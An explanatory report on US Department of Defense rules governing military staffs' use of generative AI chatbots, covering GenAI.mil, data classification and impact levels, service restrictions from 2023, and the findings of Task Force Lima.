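# US Department of Defense Rules for Generative AI Use by Military Staffs

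## What military staffs do with chatbots, and what kinds of rule bind them

The US Department of Defense (DoD) governs its personnel's use of generative AI through statutes, directives, memoranda and service orders. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content from a prompt, and military staffs mostly use it through chatbots built on large language models. The Navy and the Space Force restricted such tools in 2023. DoD now supplies them itself through GenAI.mil, a platform of commercial chatbots for military personnel, civilians and contractors that opened on 9 December 2025 (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). About 1.7 million of DoD's 3 million people had used the platform by September 2026, according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026). Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2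 million users in one week* (2026), published a day later, gave a higher count. Both figures came from senior officials, and they are hard to reconcile.

Much of that use is routine office work. DoD owes Congress more than 1,400 reports a year, and its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has urged employees to write them with GenAI.mil, according to TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'*. Staff advice is more sensitive. It consists of the summaries, estimates, options and recommendations that officers and civilians prepare for a commander or senior official. It is not obvious how far DoD's rules limit that advice when a chatbot has helped write it, or whether DoDD 3000.09, the directive on autonomous weapons, applies to decision-support tools, which are software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes.

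Older department rules have "DoD" in their titles and newer ones have "DoW", and both kinds are in force. The executive order of 5 September 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), brought back "Department of War" as a secondary title. "Department of Defense" remains the legal name because Congress set it by statute. In July 2026 the House voted 216 to 212 for a defence bill that would write the change into law (Freking, 2026, *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill*). In late October the department's spokesman was still asking Congress to make the new name law, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law*.

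### From the commander's question to the recommendation

A staff gathers information and develops plans for a commander, who alone decides. For example, if a division orders a brigade to hold a river line, the brigade commander asks the staff how to do it with the troops available. An Army staff answers through the military decision-making process, which has seven steps: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, the development, analysis, comparison and approval of courses of action (the alternative plans put before the commander), and production of the order. Larger headquarters often give the work to an operational planning team, which War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, describes as a temporary group of officers from operations, intelligence, logistics and other fields.

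The brigade staff first reads the division's order to identify its tasks, limits and deadlines. A chatbot can summarise the order. During mission analysis, each section writes an estimate of its field, such as the enemy's strength or the state of the bridges, and a chatbot can write the first draft. The staff then develops courses of action, such as a defence on the near bank and a defence further back with a strong reserve. It plays each one through against the enemy's likely reactions, compares them and recommends one. The commander accepts the recommendation, changes it or rejects it, and the staff writes the order.

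A chatbot that lists the strengths and weaknesses of each option leaves the ranking to the officers, but one that scores the options has in effect written the recommendation. Staffs often compare options in a table of scores. Suppose the near-bank defence scores 1 for safety, 3 for speed and 3 for supply, and the defence in depth scores 3, 1 and 2. With equal weights, the near-bank defence wins by 7 to 6. If the weight on safety is doubled, it loses by 8 to 9. How much weight safety deserves is the commander's judgement, and a ranking shown without its weights hides that judgement.

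*Artificial Staff, Human Command* (Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, 2026), an article by three Army captains for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes how a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI tools in its staff work during a training rotation in Louisiana. The tools extracted tasks and deadlines from the division's order, and the brigade sent its battalions a complete warning order within an hour. Later the plans officer talked through the scheme in front of a map for twenty minutes while software transcribed him. Half an hour after that, the staff had a first draft of the brigade order in the correct format. The executive officer also had a tool generate awkward questions about the plan. The staff finished three full orders in roughly 23 hours each, which the captains consider much faster than most brigades. The captains had no comparison brigade, so the size of the gain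 is their own estimate.

This staff developed its courses of action by hand and kept AI away from the commander's intent, the acceptance of risk and the authorisation of fires. The captains say that boundary comes from the nature of command, not from a regulatory prohibition. Another unit could draw the line elsewhere, and parts of the Army are exploring doing so. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, an experimental tool from the Army Research Laboratory that generates courses of action and could shorten planning from days or hours to seconds. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) shows student officers at the college reviewing an AI's account of how the enemy would react, during a November 2025 exercise. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf,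 2026) reports that the Army has tried generative AI in planning events and command exercises for several years.

### Why a chatbot can be fluent and wrong

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. To train the model, the developer adjusts billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, then adjusts them again to favour answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. This basic procedure does not include looking up facts. If the division's order names a boundary "Phase Line Amber", the word "Amber" becomes very probable in the right place. If the order names no boundary, the model may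 still supply a name, because a plausible name is often more probable than a statement that none exists. Grammar and military format are regular and easy to predict, so a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. Chatbots that search documents or run calculations before answering make fewer such errors, but they still make some.

The brigade in Louisiana had this problem. Lajeunesse and colleagues list wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines, control measures that were not in the original order, and travel times off by thirty to sixty minutes. In the river example, an hour's error could determine whether the reserve arrives before the enemy has crossed.

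### Data categories and security approvals

What a staff officer may type into a chatbot depends first on the category of the information. The government classifies information whose release would damage national security, grading it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret by how severe the damage would be. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) falls below that threshold, but law or policy still requires the government to protect it. *Generative AI at the DoW*, a guide for service members by the law firm Tully Legal, gives health data, logistics movements and some operational plans as examples of CUI.

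DoD assigns cloud services an Impact Level according to the data they may hold. Level 2 is for public and other low-sensitivity information, and Level 4 is for CUI. Impact Level 5 (IL5) is for CUI that needs stronger protection and for unclassified national security systems. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, calls it the highest level for unclassified data. Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret. The brigade in Louisiana worked in an unclassified training environment, but in a war the division's order would very probably be classified, and the staff could not lawfully paste it into an IL5 chatbot.

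A system also needs an authority to operate (ATO) before it runs on a DoD network. A designated official reviews the evidence on its security and grants the ATO if they judge the remaining risk acceptable, usually for a fixed term and on stated conditions. Impact Levels and ATOs concern the protection of data and networks, so a chatbot with both approvals can still give wrong answers, such as an incorrect travel time.

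### The ranks of rule

DoD's rules on AI have several levels of authority, and their titles are a poor guide to how binding they are. The table shows what usually applies. The waiver authorities in the last column follow from the chain of command, but a particular document can name a different one.

| Kind of rule | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the President's signature | All of DoD, including the Secretary | Congress, by amendment; an official only where the statute grants that power |
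| Presidential memorandum | The President | The agencies it addresses | The President, or an official it names |
| DoD directive | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary | All DoD components | The Secretary or Deputy, or an official it names |
| DoD instruction | A principal staff assistant, such as an under secretary | All DoD components, within that official's field | The signer or a superior, or an official it names |
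| Secretary's memorandum | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary | The components it addresses | The Secretary or Deputy |
| CDAO memorandum | The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer | Depends on the authority that the Secretary has delegated | The CDAO or a superior |
| Service order or message | A service's leadership or a commander | That service or command | The issuer or a superior, but only for requirements the service itself added |
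| Voluntary toolkit | Usually the CDAO | Nobody, unless an order makes it compulsory | No waiver needed |

The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), itself an instruction, defines directives, instructions and manuals, the middle ranks of the department's rules. A new directive assigns responsibilities, contains no procedures and can be at most twelve pages long. An instruction makes policy within one official's field and may include general procedures, while a manual gives the detailed steps. The 2026 instruction also allows waivers of the standards for drafting and processing these documents, but such a waiver does not excuse a unit from what the documents require.

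The timetable for issuing directives and instructions helps explain why so much AI policy is set by memorandum. A new directive or instruction takes 160 working days after the responsible office finishes its draft, or 192 with an optional early legal review. For urgent matters, DoD can issue a directive-type memorandum, which takes 91 working days and lapses after two years unless extended. A memorandum from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary skips this process and still makes policy for the whole department. Such memoranda are also harder for outsiders to find, because DoD's official website shows the unclassified ones only to holders of a DoD access card.

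The position of the CDAO is less settled. The abbreviation stands for both the officer, currently Cameron Stanley, and the office. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by Congress's audit agency, describes the CDAO as having primary policy oversight of how DoD develops and deploys AI, including Responsible AI, DoD's programme for applying its AI ethical principles. In 2023 the CDAO reported to the Deputy Secretary, and the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) put the office in charge of a task force on generative AI alongside "other Principal Staff Assistants". In August 2025 DoD moved the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Only principal staff assistants can sign instructions, and the 2026 instruction on issuances does not list the CDAO as one.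 A new DoD-wide instruction on chatbots therefore seems to need the under secretary's signature, and a CDAO memorandum seems to bind the services only as far as the office's charter or a written delegation from the Secretary allows.

### What happens to a service member who breaks a rule

Service members are subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the armed forces, which has no article on AI. The law firm Tully Legal gives the hypothetical example of a military company's second-in-command who enters classified details into GenAI.mil to produce a weekly report. The firm thinks she could be charged under Article 92 for disobeying a lawful general order and under Article 134 for conduct that harms good order and discipline. She could also receive non-judicial punishment from her commander, be administratively separated, or lose her security clearance. The firm sells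 legal defence and cites no actual case, so its example is evidence of which charges are available, but not of how often commanders bring them.

Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes disobedience of orders and of regulations that command or forbid something, so ignoring a voluntary toolkit is not by itself an offence. The firm also warns that an officer who signs a report containing something a chatbot made up may be liable under Article 107, on false official statements. That overstates the risk for an honest mistake, because Article 107 requires that the signer knew the statement was false and meant to deceive. Dereliction of duty, also in Article 92, is a better fit for a careless signature because it requires only negligence, but the prosecution must show that the officer had a duty to check. Civilian employees are generally outside the Code. They face administrative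 discipline up to dismissal, and anyone who mishandles classified information may be prosecuted in the civilian courts.

### Main documents by date

- **February 2020:** Secretary of Defense memorandum adopting the AI Ethical Principles
- **May 2021:** Deputy Secretary memorandum on Responsible AI
- **2022:** Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway
- **25 January 2023:** DoDD 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", reissued
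- **10 August 2023:** Deputy Secretary memorandum establishing Task Force Lima
- **September 2023:** Department of the Navy guidance on generative AI
- **September 2023:** Space Force memorandum pausing the use of web-based generative AI
- **2023:** Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy
- **October 2024:** National Security Memorandum 25 on AI, with its governance framework
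- **December 2024:** National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025
- **December 2024:** CDAO toolkit for generative AI
- **5 September 2025:** Executive Order 14347 on the name "Department of War"
- **9 December 2025:** Announcement of GenAI.mil
- **January 2026:** Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War
- **20 January 2026:** DoW Instruction 5025.01, "DoW Issuances Program"

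## Which information may go into which chatbot

When an officer types a prompt into a public chatbot, the text goes to a company's servers. The software there logs it, and the company may keep the log. An intruder may later read it. The language model does not change during the conversation, but the company may later train a new model on the log, and other users might then get that model to repeat parts of what the officer typed. DoD and the services set limits in the autumn of 2023 mainly in response to these risks.

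### The Navy and Space Force restrictions of 2023

Jane Rathbun, then the Navy's acting chief information officer, issued guidance on 6 September 2023 that treated stored prompts as an operational security risk, because an adversary could use scraps of information in them to work out what a unit is doing. According to Federal News Network, she told personnel that the Navy's existing policy on sensitive information also covered chatbots. In practice, a sailor could give a public chatbot only text that the Navy had already cleared for public release, which DoD labels "Distribution A".

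Rathbun wrote that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases" until the Navy had investigated, identified and approved the security controls they needed, but she did not ban them. A ship's staff could ask ChatGPT to shorten a published press release, but using it to plan a patrol would go against her advice. She also held each organisation's leaders accountable for any vulnerabilities, violations and unintended consequences that resulted from their people's use of the models, so a commanding officer might have to answer for a clerk's careless prompt. For the longer term, she promised rules and access through Jupiter, the Navy's data and analytics platform.

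The Space Force went further on 29 September 2023, when Lisa Costa, its chief technology and innovation officer, sent a memo to all Guardians (members of the service). She paused the use of any government data in web-based generative AI and wrote that such tools "are not authorized" on government systems without specific approval, according to a Bloomberg report in Stars and Stripes. Federal News Network reported that the ban covered any work publication, even if the Guardian gave the tool only public information. By that account, Guardians, unlike sailors, needed approval to have a chatbot shorten a press release.

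The pause affected at least 500 people who had been using Ask Sage, according to its founder, Nicolas Chaillan. The platform gives government users access to several companies' models. Chaillan, who had earlier served as the first chief software officer of the Air Force and Space Force, called the pause "a very short-sighted decision." He had already complained by email to Costa and other senior officials that it would put the United States years behind China. He also argued that the Air Force had approved his product.

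Chaillan also argued that the ban would make data less safe. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*, he predicted that people who could not use these tools on government equipment would turn to their own devices and private accounts. This is usually called shadow IT, meaning computing that an organisation neither approves nor sees. He said Guardians had used Ask Sage for six months with no reported security incident.

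Chaillan had a commercial interest in the outcome, and his claim that the platform met security requirements needs qualifying. A Pentagon spokesman had told Bloomberg that July that the services could temporarily authorise Ask Sage for information releasable to the public, but the company was still seeking approval for controlled information. The shadow IT argument is stronger. By Chaillan's account, some DoD users were already paying Ask Sage's $30 monthly fee themselves, which suggests that a ban would not remove the demand.

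The service cited cybersecurity, data handling and procurement rules. Its spokeswoman, Maj. Tanya Downsworth, described a "temporary, strategic pause" to protect the data of the service and its members, and said the Space Force would encourage pilot projects in the meantime. A Pentagon spokesperson also raised concerns about whether users could trace and trust the models' answers. Costa nevertheless wrote in the same memo that generative AI would "undoubtedly revolutionize our workforce".

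Costa planned to issue new guidance within 30 days, though Downsworth said only that this was possible. The Space Force does not appear to have announced an end to the pause, but approved tools have since become available. In June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory opened NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot on DoD's unclassified network, to airmen and Guardians. By 2 February 2026 the Space Force had adopted GenAI.mil, as had the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. Costa had barred only unapproved tools, so the service could adopt approved ones without revoking her memo. The memo may still apply to a Guardian who opens an unapproved public website at work.

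### How harmless facts become sensitive

Costa attributed the pause to "data aggregation risks," according to *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Aggregation means combining facts that reveal little on their own.

Suppose that the Space Force runs 12 satellite ground stations. An adversary knows that one of them will shut down for a week next year for a refit, but not which one or when. There are 12 × 52 = 624 possible combinations of station and week. Three people then use the same public chatbot:

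- A personnel clerk asks it to polish an email cancelling all leave in the second and third weeks of March. The email names no station, so on its own it leaves 12 × 2 = 24 combinations.
- An administrator asks for hotels near one particular station for a team of visiting antenna engineers, but gives no dates. On its own this leaves 52 combinations.
- A supply sergeant asks for a packing list for antenna parts that must arrive just before the second week of March. On its own this points to a week but not to a station.

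Together, the first two prompts leave two possible combinations, and the third makes one of them much more likely. Anyone who can read all three has a good idea of where and when the service will lose contact with some of its satellites.

None of the three people typed a secret, and none could see the others' prompts. Individual care would not have prevented the leak, because the sensitive fact emerged only when the prompts were read together in the company's logs. The adversary would still need access to those logs and have to guess that the prompts concerned the same event. Military email addresses on the accounts would make that guess easier. US classification rules address this effect by allowing officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that the separate items do not.

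The risk of aggregating prompts is a reason to control where they are stored as well as what they contain. This risk remains on a government platform. If 1.7 million people put their work into one system that keeps chat histories, the collection may be more sensitive than was assumed in approving any single prompt.

### The interim guidance of October 2023

DoD-wide guidance followed on 15 October 2023. The CDAO, then Craig Martell, kept the text internal, but a spokesperson described its main points to DefenseScoop for its article *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*.

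DoD required risk assessments instead of banning generative AI outright. A component that wanted to use generative AI had to document the risks of that use, decide which it could accept and why, and plan how to reduce the others. For example, a logistics section might want a public chatbot to summarise published shipping timetables. It could record the risks that the summary might contain a wrong date and that the prompts might reveal an interest in one port. It might accept the first risk because an officer will check every date against the timetable, and reduce the second by asking about several ports at once.

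The guidance prohibited personnel from entering classified information or controlled unclassified information (CUI), including personal and health data, into publicly available tools. All data, code, text and media also needed approval for public release before anyone used them as input. The draft agenda of an internal meeting, for example, might be neither classified nor CUI, but it still could not go into a public chatbot unless it had been cleared for release.

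All personnel were accountable for the outcomes and decisions they reached with the help of generative AI. According to the spokesperson, DoD prohibited certain inputs but only advised personnel to verify and cross-check what the tools produced, and only encouraged them to label documents written with such help.

The guidance did not override existing law or policy on security and operations, which already prohibited releasing classified information and CUI. The uncertain reach of the CDAO's authority therefore matters less for the input rules. Capt. M. Xavier Lugo, the naval officer who led Task Force Lima, DoD's study group on generative AI, told DefenseScoop that his team was restating those older prohibitions. He saw no need to cut off access to public chatbots, because they were useful for experiments and for first drafts unrelated to operations. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew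 how much of a model's training data or other people's prompts an outsider could extract by questioning it.

DoD encouraged the services to set stricter limits of their own, so the Space Force could keep its pause. Even under the strict input rule, a staff could reveal its plans using only public information. For example, a staff planning to hold a river line could ask a public chatbot about the published load limits of every bridge on one stretch of the river, and the choice of questions would show where the staff expected to fight. Operational security rules cover such a case, but an officer who checks only whether the text has been released could miss it.

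### GenAI.mil and its approval for CUI

Task Force Lima advised DoD to supply its own secure tools, and the services had begun to do so before the department offered a common platform. These tools included NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT chatbot. The Army also bought a service from Chaillan's company, Ask Sage. The U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* describes the service as accredited for CUI, so the company had obtained, at least for the Army, the kind of approval it lacked during the Space Force pause. James Mazol, a senior research official, said in September 2026 that roughly 80,000 people in DoD were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began.

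GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it that day in a memo to all personnel. He told them to log in, learn the platform and build it into their daily work immediately, according to *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025). He said staff could use the platform for controlled unclassified information (CUI), and the Department of War announced that every tool on it was certified to Impact Level 5 (IL5).

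Users learned less about how to handle information. In DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, published nine days after the launch, current and former personnel said they had been told not to upload personal data but had received no comprehensive guide or formal training. The department had announced free training sessions, so the complaint may partly reflect how quickly the platform arrived. In one Army office, staff who saw the first pop-up message wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. Several people asked who could see their prompts, how long the system kept them and whether the companies would train models on them. One senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use GenAI.mil until he received specific instructions.

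Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran whose company builds AI for the military, told DefenseScoop that people naturally paste in too much context, including planning details, internal emails and tactics, to get a better answer. He sells a competing product, but the behaviour is plausible because a chatbot usually gives a more useful answer when it has more background. On a public website, the main danger would be a leak to the company that runs it. On GenAI.mil, an officer is more likely to paste in a paragraph too sensitive for the platform, such as one from a classified order.

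GenAI.mil products use commercial models but run them on separate systems. A defence official told Nextgov for *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) that CUI "cannot be on a commercial model" and that engineers therefore build a separate environment for it. According to a former official, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs DoD's networks, builds the environment, finding the computing power and keeping track of users and their security conditions. The former official also said that the National Security Agency looks for ways that an attacker could get in or the model could get out. Work on the military version of ChatGPT began in February 2026. An OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July, but it opened on 31 August.

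Since that day the platform has offered three families of models: Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, originally developed by xAI. All three have IL5 approval, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic's Claude is missing because of a dispute over contract terms. The Department of War presents ChatGPT Mil as a tool for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration, so its intended use includes staff planning if the information is unclassified. To reach the site, users need a common access card (DoD's standard identity card) and a connection to the unclassified network. At launch, the page had a green banner at the top to remind users what they could share, according to Joint Base San Antonio.

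The platform had 1.1 million users by 2 February 2026, 1.3 million by the start of May and 1.5 million in June, according to a figure from Emil Michael reported in DefenseScoop (2026). Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million at the start of September. These totals work out to about 20,000 new users a day in the first eight weeks and fewer than 3,000 a day after that.

This kind of total is a poor measure of how often people use the platform, since one login may be enough to count. The number of heavy users is more informative. Harper reports Mazol's estimate that about half a million people, roughly one in six of DoD's 3 million personnel, use generative AI almost every day.

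### Personal and health data

GenAI.mil's IL5 approval does not allow users to enter every kind of CUI. The U.S. Marine Corps set out the exceptions in *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), issued as MARADMIN 018/26, a service-wide message signed on 21 January 2026. Marines, civilians and contractors may use the platform on government equipment and may enter CUI, but not personally identifiable information, protected health information or anything classified. Users are accountable for what they produce with it and must verify the output before official use.

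Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a plain-language guide for Marines, lists Social Security numbers, dates of birth, home addresses, private telephone numbers and medical records among the barred data. The Marine Corps message gives no reason for excluding them. The most likely reason is privacy law, which places duties on any federal system that holds records about individuals, and an IL5 approval does not by itself satisfy those duties.

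The exclusion affects ordinary staff work such as awards packages and performance reviews, which normally name a person and describe their career. Soon after the launch, personnel told DefenseScoop about using GenAI.mil for both. A Marine can remove the identifying details and ask for a better opening paragraph, but cannot upload the file as it is. In planning, a table showing that a battalion has 40 people unfit for duty may be acceptable as CUI, but a list of their names and injuries is not.

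On 28 January 2026 the Department of the Navy, which includes the Marine Corps, made GenAI.mil its mandatory platform for generative AI. Three senior offices, including the chief information officer's, issued the order in a memo. Edwards (2026) reports in *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* that the memo repeated the ban on personal and health data. Commands had 15 days to report every generative AI capability they had or planned, on both classified and unclassified systems. Within 45 days, the owners of those capabilities would receive notice to begin consolidating them. All organisations had to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April.

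The Marine Corps message and the Navy memo differ on tools other than GenAI.mil. The Marine Corps message announced the end of NIPRGPT but said that CamoGPT and similar systems remained authorised for their approved purposes. A week later, the Navy memo directed all users in the department to move to GenAI.mil. The Marine guide still lists CamoGPT as authorised, and it cites an order of July 2026, so it postdates the Navy deadline. Marines therefore appear able to keep using CamoGPT, although the service wants general work done on GenAI.mil. A command that wants to build or buy a separate tool must first get approval from the deputy commandant for information.

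Outside the Navy Department, policy on older tools varies. The Air Force chose to retire NIPRGPT in favour of GenAI.mil, while the Army kept access to existing models. The ban on uploading personal data appears to cover all of GenAI.mil, since the DoD personnel who described it in December 2025 came from several services. The explicit ban on health data is documented for the Navy and Marine Corps. But a medical record that identifies a patient contains personal data, so an Army staff would be unwise to assume it may upload one.

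### What staffs may use on classified networks

Nobody may put classified information into GenAI.mil's unclassified service. Secret work needs a model approved at Impact Level 6, and Top Secret work needs one approved at Impact Level 7.

On 1 May 2026 DoD announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on both levels "for lawful operational use". An agreement does not itself grant authority to operate. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reported that it was unclear which companies already had full authorisation for the classified networks, and Pentagon spokespeople did not answer the question that day.

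GenAI.mil itself seems not to have reached those networks by late September. In Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), Andrew Mapes, then acting deputy to the CDAO, described extending it to Levels 6 and 7 as a plan. On 22 September, Mazol still used the future tense about bringing frontier models to the Secret and Top Secret networks and to special access programmes, which restrict especially sensitive information to named people.

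Some staffs already use large language models on classified systems through other software. The most prominent example is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines intelligence and operational data for military users. Maven used Claude until DoD's dispute with Anthropic. Michael told reporters that by 10 September 2026 all the Maven work had moved to other suppliers, as had about 90% of DoD's classified AI work overall. He also said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael was defending his own department's decision, so his account of user opinion is not independent evidence of quality.

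Other classified tools predate GenAI.mil. DefenseScoop mentions SIPRGPT, whose name refers to the Secret network, and the U.S. Army planned to extend its Ask Sage workspace to that network and more highly classified networks. A staff officer therefore cannot rely on one DoD-wide list of permitted classified chatbots, and must check which tools their own network offers and whether each is approved for the document's classification and special handling rules. An officer with a Secret clearance still cannot put every Secret document into every Secret tool, because access also depends on a need to know.

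The same model can appear on both sides of this boundary, which makes mistakes easier. An officer might use ChatGPT in the morning on GenAI.mil, which may hold CUI, and in the afternoon in Maven, which may hold classified data.

### Whether public chatbots remain restricted

Staffs still may not enter CUI or classified information into public chatbots. The Marine Corps message of January 2026 cites the DoD guidance of October 2023 and the Navy guidance of September 2023 as authorities, which indicates that both were still in force. The Marine guide states that the commercial versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are not authorised for CUI. GenAI.mil gave staffs an approved alternative but did not relax the rule on public websites.

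DoD has not imposed a general ban on using chatbots outside GenAI.mil with information cleared for public release. A service or command may impose its own ban, and the Space Force's requirement for specific approval may still be in effect. Hegseth's launch memo does not change this, because an instruction to use GenAI.mil every day is not permission to use other products.

The temptation that Chaillan described in 2023 also remains. Before GenAI.mil, some troops had used public chatbots for administrative work, and one official worried that they had exposed government data to the companies. In September 2026 another official told Vincent that they paid for Claude at home and did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox or connect to other software. A difference that large gives people a reason to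 break the rules, though the official's remarks don't show that government information went into Claude.

### Matching the data to the tool

A staff officer has to know a document's category before choosing a chatbot. The label may be missing or wrong, and an officer who follows a wrong label can put the document into the wrong tool. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that DoD launched a pilot in October 2026 that uses AI to manage classification and the handling of sensitive information. The memo behind the pilot attributed "dysfunction" to outdated classification procedures.

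The staff of the brigade on the river may handle several categories of information in one task. They may ask a public chatbot to explain a published Army manual, unless the unit forbids it. They may put a training order marked CUI into GenAI.mil, but the personnel officer must first remove the names and medical details from any annex. They would need a tool on the Secret network even to summarize a Secret wartime order. If the personnel officer combines several CUI documents, they must also consider whether the combination has become classified.

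The table shows the usual rules in late 2026. A service or command may have stricter ones. The table's limits on personal and health data in GenAI.mil follow the Navy and Marine Corps rules.

| Type of data | Public chatbot | GenAI.mil, unclassified service | Other approved unclassified tools, such as CamoGPT | Approved tools on classified networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared for public release | Yes, unless the service or command requires approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
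| Unclassified and not CUI, but not cleared for release | No | Yes | Yes, within the tool's approval | Yes, within the tool's approval |
| CUI without personal or health data | No | Yes | Only if the tool has approval for CUI | Yes, within the tool's approval |
| Personally identifiable information | No | No | Only if the tool's approval covers it | Only if the tool's approval covers it |
| Protected health information | No | No | Only if the tool's approval covers it | Only if the tool's approval covers it |
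| Confidential or Secret | No | No | No | Only on a network and tool approved for that level |
| Top Secret | No | No | No | Only on a network and tool approved for Top Secret |
| Special access programme material | No | No | No | Only in a tool that the programme itself has approved |

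## What Task Force Lima found and what its successor does

Task Force Lima studied generative AI for DoD from August 2023 to December 2024. DoD asked it to determine which kinds of staff work a chatbot should do. Limits on what a staff officer may type into a chatbot protect data, but they do not resolve that question.

### The mandate and the 15 areas

In a memo of 10 August 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks told the task force to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" generative AI across the department. It could offer guidance and recommendations to the bodies that make policy, but it could not make rules itself. Its lessons were to go to the Responsible AI Working Council, where the department's components coordinate their work on Responsible AI.

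Hicks set five objectives:

- speed up promising projects
- join scattered research efforts into one DoD community
- evaluate solutions across doctrine, organisation, training, equipment, leadership, personnel, facilities and policy
- educate the workforce and build a culture of responsible use
- coordinate with other agencies, foreign partners, universities, civil society and industry

The third objective covered more than the software, such as the new training or doctrine that officers may need when they plan with a chatbot. But Hicks did not ask the task force to list forbidden uses.

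The task force spent 12 months analysing hundreds of workflows, according to Radha Plumb, then the CDAO, in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell*. A workflow is a sequence of tasks, such as turning overnight reports into a morning briefing. The task force grouped them into 15 areas, which appear on a web page, CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*:

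- **Warfighting (eight areas):** command and control and decision support; operational planning; logistics; weapons development and testing; uncrewed and autonomous systems; intelligence; information operations; cyber operations
- **Enterprise management (seven areas):** financial systems; human resources; enterprise logistics and supply chain; health care information; legal analysis and compliance; procurement; software development and cybersecurity

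The staff of the brigade on the river would work in several of these areas. Writing courses of action is operational planning, scoring them for the commander is decision support, and estimating the enemy's strength is intelligence. The task force therefore saw staff advice as one of the main uses of generative AI. But the areas are broad and are defined by subject rather than by the harm a mistake could do. "Decision support" covers both a chatbot that shortens a report and one that tells the commander which plan to choose.

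### The four findings

DoD published only the executive summary of the task force's report, CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*. Its first finding is that generative AI has widespread uses in both operations and administration, but that units can realise them only by experimenting. Units' pilots were already running into substantial problems, especially when a unit tried to extend a small trial to many users.

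In its second finding, the task force named four limits of the technology: false output (usually called hallucination), poor explainability, security weaknesses and a shortage of good test methods. Poor explainability means that a user cannot tell why the model gave a particular answer. If a staff officer asks a chatbot why it prefers a defence on the near bank, it will give reasons. But it produces those reasons by predicting text, just as it produced the recommendation, and they may not be what led to the recommendation.

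Third, DoD lacked skilled people and computing power. Many pilots depended on unusual leaders who had deep technical knowledge and could work with commercial developers. Even the most advanced pilots were short of computing resources.

Fourth, the task force found that DoD had to change its own policies. DoD had designed its purchasing process for hardware, which changes little after delivery, whereas a language model needs repeated testing as it changes. The task force also judged that new security concerns about generative AI arose faster than the process for authorising software on a network could handle them.

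### When is a chatbot "well suited"?

The task force stated the limits on use most clearly in its second finding. It said leaders must "only deploy GenAI in situations for which it is well suited" and users must understand the technology's capabilities and limits "before deploying GenAI in safety or security critical applications".

The first requirement applies to every use and the second only to critical ones. The published summary does not define "well suited" or "safety or security critical", or name anyone to decide whether a use qualifies. A comparison of courses of action could be classified either way. Soldiers may die if it contains a wrong travel time, which is a good reason to call it safety critical. But engineers often reserve that term for systems whose failure causes harm directly, such as flight controls, and a commander reviews staff advice before anyone acts on it.

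The shortage of test methods makes suitability hard to establish even for simple work. Suppose the brigade wants to know whether a chatbot can extract the tasks from a division's order. Officers take 100 old orders, list the tasks in each by hand and compare the chatbot's lists with theirs. Even if the chatbot gets all 100 right, it could still have an error rate of 3%, because a tool with that rate has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of passing the whole test. The result also applies only to the version the officers tested, which the supplier may replace within months.

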